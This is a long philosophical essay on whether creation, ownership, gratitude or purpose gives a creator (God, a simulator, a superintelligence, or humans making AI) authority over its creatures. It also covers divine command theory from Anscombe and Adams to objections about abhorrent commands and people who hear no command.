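Barbeyrac's defenders could retreat to the weaker claim that creation gives God only a power to impose duties, and that we have no duty until he uses it. Similarly, I have the power to make you a promise now, but I don't yet owe you anything. Every duty would then still come from a command, as Pufendorf wanted. But it would remain a moral fact that God has this power and your neighbour doesn't, and God couldn't have created that fact by command. I think Leibniz is right about this, though it doesn't show that duties can exist without a commander.

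### Burlamaqui on power, wisdom and goodness

Burlamaqui takes up the same problem in *Of the foundation of sovereignty, or the right of commanding*, a chapter of his *Principles of Natural Law* (1747). He first rules out natural authority between perfect equals, since any reason for one to rule the other would equally justify the reverse. A natural ruler must differ from its subjects in some way, and Burlamaqui considers strength, excellence and having created them.

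Burlamaqui rejects strength as the basis of a right to command. He argues that we should first try to resist a malignant being and, if possible, destroy it. If we have a right to resist, we can't also have an obligation to obey. When resistance would only make things worse, we should submit for a while, but we keep the right to escape as soon as we can.

Excellence fails to establish a right to command for a different reason. Burlamaqui readily admits that some being has a better nature than his, but that only commits him to a belief about it. He can still sincerely judge that his own intelligence is good enough to direct his life. Before he submits his will to the being's, he wants to know whether it means to help him, harm him or leave him alone.

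Against Barbeyrac, Burlamaqui imagines a creator who made its creatures only to make them miserable. Such a creator would have no right to their obedience. This is a good counterexample to the claim that creation is sufficient for authority, though creation might still give authority to a creator who wasn't cruel.

Burlamaqui himself holds that the right to command comes from superior power together with wisdom and goodness. He asks us to suppose we are completely convinced that our creator is wise and made us so that we would be happy. We couldn't help approving of its rule, because following its directions would be the surest way to be happy. If we disobeyed and things went badly, we would blame ourselves.

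Burlamaqui thinks the right to command requires power, wisdom and kindness together. Someone who wishes me well isn't thereby my master, and a few kind acts call only for gratitude. This is stricter than Pufendorf, who had listed great benefits among the just grounds for command. Burlamaqui is less consistent about power. He first says that wisdom and kindness would strictly be enough to bind rational creatures, and that rulers need force because people are careless and passionate. But in a note he says force is a necessary part of the foundation of any obligation a superior imposes.

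The weakness in Burlamaqui's account is the step from happiness to obligation. Someone who ignores a wise and kind being's directions may well reproach himself for it, but as Owens points out, being foolish isn't the same as failing in an obligation. Burlamaqui treats this self-reproach as the mark of obligation because he thinks an obligation is a very strong motive that reason approves of. The prospect of happiness answers one of Barbeyrac's two questions, why someone would want to obey, but not the other, whether he must.

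Adding goodness deals with the cruel creator, but it may only remove an objection to the creator's authority without supplying a reason for it. A patient who can't breathe without a machine depends completely on her doctor, but even a doctor who is wise and devoted to her has to ask before operating. Burlamaqui could reply that no doctor is perfectly wise or good, and perhaps the case of God is different. But it's hard to see how that reply would give authority to a being that is merely much better than a doctor.

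### A being that is only stronger and cleverer

Burlamaqui divides superior beings into the benevolent, the malignant and the indifferent. He says that an indifferent being, by which he means one that leaves us alone, leaves us as free as if it didn't exist. But a superintelligence could give us orders for its own purposes without caring whether they helped or hurt us. For example, it might order everyone to fast on Wednesdays to simplify some calculation. Burlamaqui doesn't discuss such a being, but on his principles it has no right to command, because its subjects have no reason to approve of its rule.

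We also cannot infer that a being is good because it is clever. Burlamaqui assumes that we are completely convinced of the ruler's goodness, but a being much cleverer than us might convince us of almost anything. Our approval would then be poor evidence that it deserved to rule. A talent for persuasion would make a malignant being more dangerous without giving it any more authority.

Such a being could still ask for our consent. Hobbes thought that agreements made out of fear are binding where there is no government to forbid them, so on his view the being could create an obligation by threatening people until they promised to obey. Pufendorf disagreed. A section of *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* is titled "Fear invalidates Promises, and Pacts". If he is right, people who promised to fast because the being had threatened to end the world wouldn't be bound by their promise. They could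 be bound if the being made no threats and offered a fair exchange, such as curing a disease in return for a weekly fast. But they would then owe the fast because they had promised it, as they would to a human doctor who had made the same bargain.

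## Locke and after: what creatures owe their creator

Burlamaqui's cruel creator shows that making people isn't enough to earn their obedience. It leaves open whether a decent creator has some claim on us that a decent stranger lacks. Philosophers who think so have argued that a maker owns what it makes, that creatures owe thanks for their lives and can give thanks by obeying, or that creatures ought to do whatever their maker made them for. These arguments depend on different facts about the creator. Creatures owe thanks only if the creator has done them some good, whereas an owner can forbid people to damage its property without having done anything for them.

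### Ownership

The English philosopher John Locke gives the classic argument from ownership in section 6 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He says that people without a government are free but may not kill themselves or harm one another, because God made them all and they are therefore his property, "made to last during his, not one another's pleasure".

Locke's argument assumes that a maker owns what he makes and that nobody may destroy what belongs to someone else without the owner's permission. If God made us, a man who kills himself destroys something that isn't his, which is wrong even if God has commanded nothing. The argument also explains how suicide could be wrong even though the person who dies has chosen it. It is an odd account of murder, because it treats killing as damage to God's property. Locke also mentions that people are equal and independent, which seems a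 better reason not to kill them.

Anyone who argues this way has to explain why parents don't own their children. Locke faced this problem in the *First Treatise*, written against Sir Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy. Filmer held that everyone is born a subject of his father and that royal power comes from fatherhood. In the sixth chapter, "Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood", Locke complains that Filmer gives no reason for this, so he takes up one he has heard from others, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life.

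Locke answers that someone who gives a thing away doesn't always have a right to take it back. He also argues that fathers don't give life. To do that, a father would have to fashion the parts of a living creature, fit them together and put a soul into them, which no father knows how to do. If he had made his child, he should be able to say what each part is for and repair it when it goes wrong. Most fathers aren't even thinking of having a child when they conceive one. And if begetting did give parents dominion, the mother would have at least an equal share, so the father couldn't be an absolute monarch.

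These answers deny parents a maker's claim over their children, but they don't rule out such a claim by a more skilful maker. Locke admits that someone who really could build a living creature "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". A simulator that designed each of us in detail might have a claim like God's. One that only set some physical laws running and waited to see what happened would be closer to Locke's ignorant father.

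Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Locke's test is too strict even for ordinary property. Someone who plants and waters a seed doesn't fully understand how the tree grows, but she still owns the tree. If people can own what they make without fully understanding it, Locke needs another reason why parents don't own their children. The obvious one is that children are people, and that would also count against God's owning us.

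Locke's remark about gifts also raises a problem, because if God gave us our lives, perhaps they are now ours. A defender can reply that God only lent them, but lenders normally agree terms with borrowers beforehand, and nobody can agree to anything before they exist.

The argument came back in the 1970s. Baruch Brody, in *Morality and Religion Reconsidered* (1974), used the example of suicide to ask whether some moral truths hold only because certain religious claims are true. If God has property rights in us, suicide may be wrong for a reason that wouldn't exist without God. Charles Taliaferro's *God's Estate* (1992) defends a modified version of Locke's view that God owns the cosmos, against criticisms by Joseph Lombardi and Robert Young.

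All these versions assume that making something is a way of coming to own it. That is plausible for chairs, but suppose a scientist builds an adult man from materials she owns. She designed every part, knows how the parts work together and can repair them, so she passes Locke's test. Once the man wakes up and asks for water, it is very hard to believe that she may sell him or take him apart for her own convenience. She seems to have lost ownership of the materials by making them into a person.

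A defender of Locke's view that God owns us because he made us will point out that God also made the materials out of nothing and keeps them in existence. That would give God a stronger claim to own a mountain than any human has. But a scientist who made a man from atoms she had created herself still doesn't seem to own him. The defender could say instead that God's ownership of us never included a right to sell us or break us up, but then he has to explain which of an owner's rights God does have, and why.

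Belonging to someone may also be different from having to obey him. Nicholas Hadsell (2024), in *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, takes this objection from C. Stephen Layman. If I am God's property in Locke's sense, nobody may take me from God or stop him from doing as he likes with me. It doesn't follow that I have to do what he says, since a horse belongs to its rider but has no duties.

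This objection is weaker than it looks, because people, unlike horses, have a duty to respect property. If my hands belong to God and he forbids me to eat with them on Wednesdays, I misuse his property if I do. By forbidding enough other uses, an owner could get a person to do almost anything. So if making a person did confer ownership of him, it would probably also confer something close to authority over him. The premise to reject is that making a person confers ownership.

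In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), Richard Swinburne argues from the more modest premise that God owns the universe "other than man", because he created it from nothing and sustains it unaided. An owner may tell people what they can do with things he has lent them, so God can decide who uses which part of the earth. Swinburne infers that God can't command anyone to steal, since whatever God tells a man to take becomes that man's.

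The modest version explains the duty to fast surprisingly well. If the superior being made all the food, and makers own what they make, the being may decide when people can eat it. Anyone who eats on a fast day takes what isn't theirs, even in the valley where the being can't see them, and even though the being could just as well have chosen another day. An order to visit the sick would be harder to justify this way, because people who stay at home aren't misusing anybody's food. The being could make visiting the sick a condition of eating, but it would then be close to Hart's gunman, since people can't get food anywhere else.

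Swinburne accepts that ownership has limits. He thinks most people would agree that a landowner with vast estates can't create a duty to keep his unwanted corn from the starving. This example is fairly close to the case of a superintelligent being that commands us to fast. The being doesn't need the food, and if it also created us, it made us unable to live without eating. Its command would therefore not bind us if the fast did serious harm.

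### Gratitude

Swinburne's other argument starts from the principle that people have a duty to please their benefactors. Suppose a parent tells a child to go to bed at a certain time. There may be no special reason for choosing that time, but the child now has a duty to go to bed then. Swinburne says that parents are entitled to this consideration because they are, in an important way, the source of the child's being, and that the child isn't repaying them by obeying. In Enoch's terms, their orders trigger the child's existing duty to please them. Pufendorf had also counted great benefits among the just grounds for command.

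Swinburne then argues that if God exists, we depend on him far more than on our parents. Our parents could have us, and other people could help us, only because God keeps the laws of nature working. So our duty to obey God is correspondingly greater. God's command could oblige someone to care for the sick in Africa, which would otherwise be good but optional.

Swinburne thinks the duty has limits. A parent who orders a child to kill a neighbour creates no obligation, and most people would judge that even God couldn't cancel our duty not to torture the innocent. In *God and Morality* (1996), Swinburne adds that parents can't command their children to serve them day and night, and suggests that God, by choosing to create free rational beings, restricts his own right to control their lives. Because it is wrong to command what you have no right to command, a perfectly good God would never try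 to exceed these limits, but we couldn't assume the same of a simulator.

Bedtimes may not be the best evidence for the principle. A babysitter who has done very little for a child can send him to bed, but his mother can't when he is thirty, even though she has done far more for him. This suggests that parents have authority because they are looking after someone who can't yet look after himself. Secular Frontier's *Louise Antony on Obedience to God* (2011) quotes the philosopher Louise Antony saying something similar. She argues that a child has no duty to obey an abusive parent just because the parent gave him life, and that parents may expect obedience only while they are kind and competent trustees of the child's welfare.

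In "What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?" (1979), Jane English answers "nothing". She means that it is a mistake to think of what grown children ought to do for their parents as repaying a debt, not that they may neglect them. Debts come from favours that someone has asked for. If Max asks his neighbour Nina to take in his mail while he is on holiday, he owes her a similar favour later. Sacrifices that people make without being asked don't create such debts, and children never asked for their parents' sacrifices. English thinks that grown children should help their parents out of love or friendship, in proportion to the parents' needs and their own abilities. These duties last only as long as the friendship.

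On English's view, people owe no debt to God or a simulator for creating them, because they didn't ask to be created. Swinburne could agree, because he denies that children are repaying their parents. But he thinks a benefactor has a claim even on people who have never had anything to do with him, whereas English thinks a parent's claim depends on friendship. On her view, a simulator that has never made itself known has no such claim, because it isn't anybody's friend.

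Existence is also a strange benefit. A benefit normally makes someone better off than he would otherwise have been, but if God hadn't created me, I wouldn't have existed to be worse off. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can still be good for him if his life is good, even though not existing wouldn't have been worse for him. If he is right, the benefit depends on how the life goes, and people whose lives are mostly agony have little reason to be thankful for being created.

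Swinburne can avoid the puzzle by relying on a more ordinary benefit, what God does for us once we exist, such as keeping us alive from moment to moment. But it matters why someone provides a benefit. A farmer who fattens geese for their livers feeds them well, but they wouldn't owe him thanks for it. It also matters whether the giver was already obliged to help. If I push a man into a river and then pull him out, he owes me less than he would owe a passer-by who rescued him. A creator who makes creatures that will die without its help may be doing only its duty when it helps them.

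Suppose, though, that we owe a creator a great deal of gratitude. It still isn't clear that we have to obey. Mark Murphy, whose book *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) rejects all the usual arguments for a natural duty to obey God, objects that gratitude can require us to hand something over without making it the benefactor's already. As Hadsell retells his example, a friend saves my life, and gratitude may require me to give her my baseball cards. Until I do, the cards are mine. In the same way, gratitude might require people to put themselves under God's authority, but someone who refuses isn't yet under it. He is an ingrate, which is a different fault from disobedience. (Murphy thinks that people come under God's authority by submitting to it, as Christopher Dodsworth (2011) explains in *Understanding Divine Authority*.)

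Swinburne can reply that his principle asks us to please our benefactors, not to hand over authority to them, and that each command tells us how to please them. But we can please people without doing everything they ask. Swinburne himself says that where a great benefactor has given no commands, we should find out and satisfy *some* wish of his. A woman who has received a kidney from her brother ought to go to his wedding and help him when he's ill, but she needn't do whatever he says, and it wouldn't make much difference if he had given her two organs. Gratitude for a very large benefit may call for more effort and expense, but it doesn't seem to create a general duty to obey.

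William Bell and Graham Renz make a related point in *Why there is no obligation to love God*. They imagine Damien, whose parents raised him lovingly. At twenty he tells them that he doesn't care about them and cuts them off. Bell and Renz agree that this is bad, but they think Damien has violated nobody's rights, and they reserve "duty" for things that others may enforce. If an obligation is instead something we can be blamed for failing to meet, Damien may well have violated one. But people would blame him for being cruel to two people who love him, not for no longer obeying them.

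### Purpose

In the sentence about God's property, Locke also says that people are sent into the world by God's order "and about his business". This is a separate argument for obligation, because we might be obliged to do what a creator made us to do, whether or not the creator owns us or has done us any good.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick considers whether having a role in God's plan would give our lives meaning. He thinks it would depend on the role. We might exist to feed important travellers between the galaxies, or to serve as a bad example to someone else. Few people who learned this would feel that their lives made sense. Nozick wants the role to draw on things about ourselves that we value.

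Nozick is writing about meaning, but his example raises the same problem for obligation. If a purpose bound us merely because our maker had it, we would have a duty to let the travellers eat us, or at least one that weightier considerations might override. We don't seem to have even a weak duty to do so. If God had instead made us to look after each other, we should do that, but the reason would have little to do with our creator, since we should look after each other anyway.

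A morally neutral purpose is a fairer test. Suppose a couple has a child so that someone will take over the family shop. They love her and tell her about the plan when she is old enough to understand, but she becomes a dentist. They may be very disappointed, but she hasn't wronged them. Likewise, if a superior being had made humans so that somebody would fast on Wednesdays, that would explain why we exist but not why we should fast.

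The creator could make creatures that want to carry out its purpose. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) discusses artificial minds that humans might one day build to serve them. He supposes that these minds matter morally, are about as sophisticated as humans, want only to serve, enjoy it, and could leave whenever they liked. He argues that building them would still impair their autonomy. They would check what somebody else wanted before forming almost any desire of their own, and they would have the desires they did because these suited their makers. He compares them to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see.

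Bales asks whether people should create willing servants, not what those servants would owe their makers. But if he is right that makers have a moral reason not to create them, it would be strange for makers to gain a right to service by doing so. The servants' desire to obey would give them a motive to serve, but it would not oblige them to.

Bales doubts that a creator god would impair his autonomy just by designing him. He suspects that people can remain autonomous if their creator chose their goals with their flourishing in mind and left them substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it. Many theists believe God did this. Being designed to flourish is much less objectionable than being designed to feed travellers, but a creator who leaves us to decide how to flourish gives us no particular reason to do any specific thing, such as fasting on Wednesdays.

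### When humans are the creators

In *Creatures and creators*, a short paper in *Religious Studies*, Joshua Brecka (2025) asks whether artificial general intelligence, if humans create it, would owe us worship, obedience or gratitude. This puts us in the creator's position, whereas most people who judge these arguments think about what they themselves would owe. If we think the machines wouldn't owe us worship, that is some evidence that any duty to worship God comes from something other than his having created us, and the same goes for gratitude. Someone who is sure that creatures owe their creator worship could instead accept that the machines should worship us, which Brecka calls a novel view.

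If humans would have to promote the well-being of the minds they made, it becomes harder to explain why God lets his creatures suffer. Conversely, if God has no such duty to us, perhaps we would have none to the machines. Brecka sketches both possibilities without choosing between them.

A theist can reply that God, unlike human creators, makes things from nothing and is perfectly good. Locke would add that an engineer who trains a neural network without knowing how it thinks is in much the same position as a father who doesn't know how his child works. But the scientist who built a man knew exactly how he worked, and she still had no claim on him. If the theist relies on God's goodness instead, he is no longer arguing from the fact that God created us.

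The arguments from creation would, if anything, give humans authority over an artificial superintelligence, which would have to obey its makers however much cleverer it was. It would also be difficult to say who its makers were. Locke thought a mother's share in creating a child was enough to defeat the father's claim to absolute power over it, and thousands of engineers might contribute to a large artificial mind, as would everyone whose writing was used to train it.

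Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that creating a being places the greater obligation on the creator. They imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs ten dollars a month to maintain. Its owner decides to stop paying for it and buy a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, he tells it to be thankful for the time it has had, since it owes him its life. Schwitzgebel and Garza think he has this backwards. If we created beings like us, we would probably owe them more than we ordinarily owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and for much of what they were like. They compare these duties to those of a parent to a child, or a god to its creatures.

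Kant had said much the same about parents, who bring a person into the world without his consent and so have to make him content with his condition as far as they can. Hadsell tries to derive authority from a duty of this kind. Parents have to care for their children, which they can't do without the authority to decide what the children eat and when they see a doctor. Hadsell argues that God, who is also causally responsible for us, has a duty to enter into a relationship with us. Because God is holy and we aren't, he first has to make us holy. He can't simply change our characters without violating our dignity, so he has to teach us by giving commands, and therefore he has the authority to give them. This authority covers only commands that aim at making us holy, so God couldn't use it to order an atrocity.

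Kyle Swan, in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, replies that Hadsell confuses continuing responsibility with continuing authority. Parents may worry about an adult daughter's finances for the rest of their lives, and they can warn her and plead with her, but they can no longer oblige her to be home by nine. Teachers, pastors and friends can also play an important part in making someone better, but that doesn't entitle them to command that person.

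Swan seems right about this. A duty to help someone may require a person to offer help and keep offering it, but it doesn't usually give the helper whatever powers would make the help more effective.

Swan thinks that adults come under God's authority by agreeing to a covenant, as the Israelites did at Sinai when they said they would do everything God had told them. Later generations renewed the agreement, and every seven years the people gathered to hear all of it read aloud. He accepts that most people are therefore not under God's comprehensive authority, because they have made no covenant with him. Hadsell finds it strange that God should lack authority over so many people, but Swan thinks the Bible leads us to expect this, since the dietary laws bound the Israelites but not even the foreigners who lived among them.

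## Divine command theory since 1958

Swan puts most people outside God's comprehensive authority, but he doesn't suggest that they have no moral obligations. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tied moral obligation more closely to divine law. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argued that our idea of moral obligation comes from belief in a divine lawgiver and stops making sense once people give up that belief.

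Anscombe accepted the ordinary use of "ought", as when we say a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. Aristotle could call an act unjust or disgraceful, but he had no general word for illicit acts. The moral "ought" adds something like a court's verdict of guilty. Anscombe traced this sense to Christianity, which took its ethics from the Torah and for centuries taught that God's law required people to be virtuous. Many people later stopped believing in that law (she dated this, among Protestants, to the Reformation) but kept using the word. It was as if people still called each other criminals after criminal courts had been abolished and forgotten. She advised dropping the moral "ought", if that is psychologically possible, and going back to words like "unjust".

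Anscombe also replied to the prior obligation objection, which holds that anyone who believes in divine law must first judge that he ought to obey it. She compares the objectors to people who talk solemnly about "verdicts" but have forgotten about courts. When told that a verdict needs a law and a judge, they answer that even if there were a judge, we would still have to ask whether there was a Verdict on accepting his verdict. The second "Verdict" has no meaning, and Anscombe thinks the demand for a prior "ought" is empty in the same way.

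Anscombe's reply works only if the moral "ought" has no content without a law. One can also state Cudworth's objection without that word, by asking what makes God's orders laws when a stranger's orders aren't. Anscombe says only that a legislator needs superior power, which the gunman in Hart's example also has.

Her history is also open to doubt. *The philosophy and history of the moral 'ought'* argues that she misreads the Scholastics (the medieval theologians and their successors). Gregory of Rimini, for one, didn't think the natural law against lying needed a lawgiver.

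### Robert Adams on what wrongness is

Robert Adams (not the N. P. Adams who wrote about content-independence) tried to explain obligation by God's commands without making whatever God commanded obligatory. In 1973 he proposed that when some Jewish and Christian believers call an act wrong, part of what they mean is that it is contrary to the commands of a loving God. Adams thought that if God commanded cruelty for its own sake, these believers' concept of wrongness would break down, so they wouldn't call it wrong to disobey.

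This was a theory about the meaning of a word, but atheists don't mean "contrary to God's commands" when they call something wrong. So if a believer said that euthanasia was wrong and an atheist said that it wasn't, they would be talking past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many thoughtful Jews and Christians deny that an act is obligatory only if God has commanded it, and they seem to understand the word well.

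Adams (1979), in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again*, replaced the claim about meaning with a claim about what wrongness is. He modelled it on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of water. People used the word "water" competently long before anyone knew any chemistry. They knew that water is whatever has the same nature as most of the stuff they had been calling water, and that nature turned out to be H2O. A clear, tasteless liquid from space that dissolved salt and sugar but had a different chemical formula, XYZ, would not be water, even though nobody in 1750 could have told the difference. If Putnam is right, water couldn't have been anything but H2O, though nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the word.

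Adams's argument about wrongness goes like this:

1. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" knows roughly what role wrongness plays. It is a property of actions, people generally oppose what they think has it, it gives them a reason to do so, and torturing someone for fun has it.
2. Wrongness is whatever property best fills this role.
3. Given typical Christian beliefs about God, the property that best fills it is being contrary to the commands of a loving God.
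4. So, if those beliefs are true, that is what wrongness is, and it is what atheists are talking about too, just as people in 1750 were talking about H2O.

The believer and the atheist can now disagree about euthanasia. But the conclusion depends heavily on the beliefs mentioned in step 3, as Adams (1993) acknowledged in reply to a critic. People who don't hold those beliefs can accept the first two steps and look for another property to fill the role.

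### Why obligations need someone who demands

Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, argues against identifying wrongness with causing needless suffering, even though torture for fun does cause it. He holds that obligations are demands that someone makes on us in a relationship. People often have excellent reasons to do something without feeling that they *have* to do it. They feel they have to when somebody they are attached to requires it.

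Adams's best evidence comes from guilt. Suppose I have wronged a friend and we are no longer speaking. If my friend forgives me, I'm released from my guilt. If I learn that our quarrel has on the whole been good for him, the guilt becomes easier to bear but doesn't go away. Adams infers that guilt consists largely in being estranged from someone, and that the estrangement matters more than the harm. If I merely break a principle I believe in, and nobody could understandably be angry with me, I may feel ashamed, but Adams doesn't think I should feel guilty.

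Adams lists four things that affect how much reason we have to meet a demand:

- Somebody has to have actually made it.
- We have to stand in a relationship with them that we value, and it matters whether they respect and support us.
- We have more reason to comply if they are wise or admirable than if they are foolish.
- It matters what we think of the demand itself, for instance whether it revolts us.

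Human demands can meet many of these conditions and still be evil. In one sense, Adolf Eichmann had a duty to arrange the transport of Jews to the death camps, because his superiors had told him to and would have been angry if he hadn't. Adams calls this a pre-moral obligation, and it had no moral force. Human communities also sometimes fail to demand things they should. Adams rejects the sociologist Émile Durkheim's attempt to make society the source of morality, because no actual society is good enough. He argues that a loving God is good enough, and can belong to our system of relationships as its most important member.

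Some critics suggested that the theory doesn't need God to exist, since our obligations could be whatever a loving God *would* command. Adams replies that there isn't one set of commands that any loving God would give. For example, a loving God could have given different rules about euthanasia from the ones Adams thinks are in force. He also thinks people care much less about what somebody would have asked of them than about what somebody has asked.

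In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Adams added an account of goodness in which God is the Good itself and other things are good because they resemble him. On this view, God's commands create obligations but don't make anything good, so God can have reasons for his commands. Believers who call God good also mean more than that he obeys his own orders. Adams thereby gives up the more ambitious voluntarism that Bass criticised.

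### How a command becomes an obligation

Divine command theorists disagree about how God's commands are connected to our obligations, and this affects how well they can answer the prior obligation objection.

Some hold that there is one basic duty, to obey God, and that our other duties follow from it once he has told us what to do. They accept Cudworth's point that obedience must already be owed. The drawback is that at least one obligation doesn't come from a command. Even an atheist could agree that we have this duty, just as, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, privates ought to obey lieutenants even if a mix-up over promotions has temporarily left the army with none. Anyone who wanted to extend this view to a simulator would have to show that we already have a duty to obey simulators, which the appeals to ownership and gratitude didn't establish.

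Philip Quinn held that God's will *causes* our obligations, directly and without help from anything else. On this view God needs no prior duty, because he creates obligations much as he creates mountains. The Stanford entry raises three problems for it:

- Why should God's willing that people fast always produce a duty to fast? Quinn can't say that people already have a duty to obey, since he thinks that God's will causes every duty.
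- Nothing else seems to work this way. A promise explains why I have a duty by being a reason to do what I promised. It doesn't just set the duty off, as a spark sets off an explosion.
- If God's command only causes the duty, people's reason to fast is the duty and not the fact that God told them to. God then turns out not to be a practical authority.

Cudworth's distinction between causing a thing and making it what it is also counts against Quinn's account. Quinn explains how an act comes to be obligatory but doesn't say what it is for an act to be obligatory.

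Quinn once argued for his divine command theory from God's sovereignty, on the ground that every fact except those involving God's own existence depends on God's will. This argument doesn't extend to a simulator, even one that causes nearly everything in the world it simulates, because many facts don't depend on the simulator, such as those about the world it lives in.

Adams has the best answer to the prior obligation objection. If being obligatory just is being commanded by a loving God, no prior duty is needed to make the command binding, just as no further fact is needed to make H2O water. The account still risks circularity, because commands seem to be the kind of thing that imposes obligations, so we can't explain commands without mentioning obligations. Adams uses the example of Eichmann to respond that giving commands requires only obligation in the pre-moral sense, which we can explain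 by describing how people behave. God's commands then explain obligation in the full moral sense.

Adams must then explain why God's commands fill the role of obligation and a neighbour's don't. He answers by describing what God is like and how God is related to us, without appealing to any duty. The argument that obligations need demands is less secure. The Stanford entry borrows Raz's idea of a protected reason, which is a reason to do something combined with a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. Orders from an authority give people protected reasons. But if people can have such reasons without any order, refusing to call those reasons obligations seems to be only a choice of words.

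C. Stephen Evans, in *God and Moral Obligation* (2013), also models moral obligations on social ones, and he stresses that when someone has an obligation, somebody else may hold them accountable for it. A theorist who starts from accountability can say that God's standing to hold us to account, rather than a duty of ours, comes before the command. This has the same weakness as the view that creation gives God a power to impose duties, since God couldn't have given himself this standing by command. The standing also can't consist in God's greater knowledge or strength, because it concerns what someone is entitled to do, not how well they would do it. So a superintelligence wouldn't have such standing just because it was very good at keeping people in line.

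### Abhorrent commands

An order to fast is easy to accept. Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, imagines that God orders people to choose ten-year-olds at random every year and sacrifice them in a long and agonising ritual. He puts the objection as follows:

1. If divine command theory is true, whatever God commands is obligatory.
2. God could command the sacrifice.
3. So if the theory is true, the sacrifice could be obligatory.
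4. The sacrifice couldn't be obligatory.
5. So the theory is false.

Many theists deny that God could command the sacrifice, because he is good by nature. Morriston wonders whether such a God would be all-powerful, since we can apparently conceive of a being that can do everything God can do and can also choose to give this order. He thinks believers could live with a God who is only as powerful as perfect goodness allows.

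The greater difficulty is to say what God's goodness is. If God himself is the standard of goodness, then "God is good" may mean only that God is God, which doesn't rule out any command. If the standard is God's nature (his kindness, mercy and justice), the *Euthyphro* question returns, now about goodness instead of obligation. Is God good because he has these qualities, or are they good because God has them? Morriston finds the first answer far more plausible, since compassion would surely be good even if there were no God. But then God has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on him, which many divine command theorists wanted to avoid.

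Adams doesn't want his theory to depend on whether God could order people to sacrifice children. A god who gave that order wouldn't be loving, so nobody would be obliged to obey him. Adams admires the Purka clan, who apparently changed gods when theirs demanded a human sacrifice. But he admits that if wrongness is being contrary to the commands of a loving God, and there is no loving God, then the sacrifice would be neither required nor wrong.

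Adams tries to soften this. He says that if God turned out not to exist, he would give up his theory and go on believing that cruelty is wrong. Similarly, someone who thought water was XYZ and then learned that XYZ doesn't exist should look for a better theory of water instead of concluding that there is no water. This is a sensible way to respond to surprising news, but it doesn't answer Morriston's objection, which is that causing intense and prolonged suffering counts strongly against an act in every possible world, including those without a loving God, and that Adams's theory implies otherwise.

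Secular Frontier's *What could God's commands do for morality?* describes a similar case without a bad god, in which God strongly disapproves of torturing children but has never issued a command. Bill, who lives in this world, knows all this and concludes that torturing a child wouldn't be wrong. The article argues that Bill already knows enough to see that it would be, and that a command couldn't make torture wrong because a command is a fact about God, not about torture. That last claim is too strong, since my promise to visit you isn't a feature of the visit, but it can make not going wrong. Still, it is very hard to believe that Bill is right. Adams's theory works much better for the fast, because eating really wouldn't be wrong if nobody had forbidden it.

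Other theists accept that the sacrifice could be obligatory. James Rissler argues that God is so far beyond us that he might have a good reason we can't imagine. On his view, someone who can't help being certain that God has ordered them to torture a child, and who can conceive of God having some good purpose, should obey. He also thinks everybody else should try to stop them. Morriston replies with the example of a man called Abe, who is in exactly this position. Abe's pastor and the other members of his church also believe that God is good and sometimes mysterious, but they tell him to see a psychiatrist. Abe knows nothing that they don't, and his inability to get rid of the belief isn't evidence for it.

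Abe's reasoning would excuse any order, however horrible. This matters especially for a superintelligence, because people would be tempted to think that a being much cleverer than they are may have a reason they can't follow. If it could also produce Abe's kind of certainty in people, their certainty would be worthless. Neither a superintelligence nor a simulator has to be good, so no one could reply that it is incapable of giving a horrible order.

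### People who hear no command

Adams insists that God must tell people what to do before they are obligated to do it. He thinks it wouldn't be a nice game if people became guilty by failing to guess what God wanted. He also thinks that commands explain why some good acts are optional, since God may want us to do something without commanding it. Quinn preferred to base obligation on God's intentions. Ordinary cases give this view some support, since a husband who never empties the dishwasher can't excuse himself by saying that his wife didn't order him to.

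The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the two views differ. Mary speaks a language in which people can state facts but can't give commands. God tells her that he intends her to do something. On Quinn's view she now has an obligation, but on Adams's she doesn't, and she can't have one until someone teaches her people to give commands.

If obligations depend on communication, what happens to people who don't believe that God has said anything to them? Danaher, in *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory*, argues as follows:

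1. On divine command theories, someone is bound only if they know of God's commands or have successfully received them.
2. Some people don't believe in God, aren't being unreasonable, and so can't know what he has commanded.
3. So these people have no moral obligations.

Since reasonable atheists clearly have obligations, something must be wrong with the theory. A theist could deny that anyone can reasonably lack belief in God, and Danaher thinks this may be the theist's best reply. But for many people, past and present, belief in God was never a live option, and it seems harsh to call them all unreasonable.

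The usual reply is that people need to know what God has commanded but not that he commanded it. Adams says God issues a command by deliberately causing a sign that its audience could understand as conveying that command. Glenn Peoples suggests that conscience could be such a sign. An atheist whose conscience tells her that murder is wrong has received the message, whoever sent it. Erik Wielenberg, a critic of theistic ethics, objects that making someone believe she has an obligation isn't the same as commanding her to do something. If a hypnotist makes me feel that I must stand up, he hasn't given me an order.

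Evans replies that recognising an obligation is different from being able to explain it. Danaher answers that a shopper can see that something is food by looking at it, but can't tell that it is organic without finding out how the farmer grew it. If a moral obligation is likewise defined by its source, people can't recognise one without knowing that source. They also need to know the source because other people can fake the signs, as when a preacher invents divine orders for his own purposes.

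Danaher's comparison isn't quite fair to Adams's 1979 account, on which people could recognise wrongness by the role it plays, just as they recognised water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H2O. The problem comes from Adams's later claim that an obligation is a demand made within a relationship. Unlike water, which exists whether or not anyone knows what it is, a demand hasn't really been made to me if I can't recognise it as a demand. Adams needs the comparison with water to explain how atheists can know their duties, and the social theory to explain why duties come from commands, but the two conflict here.

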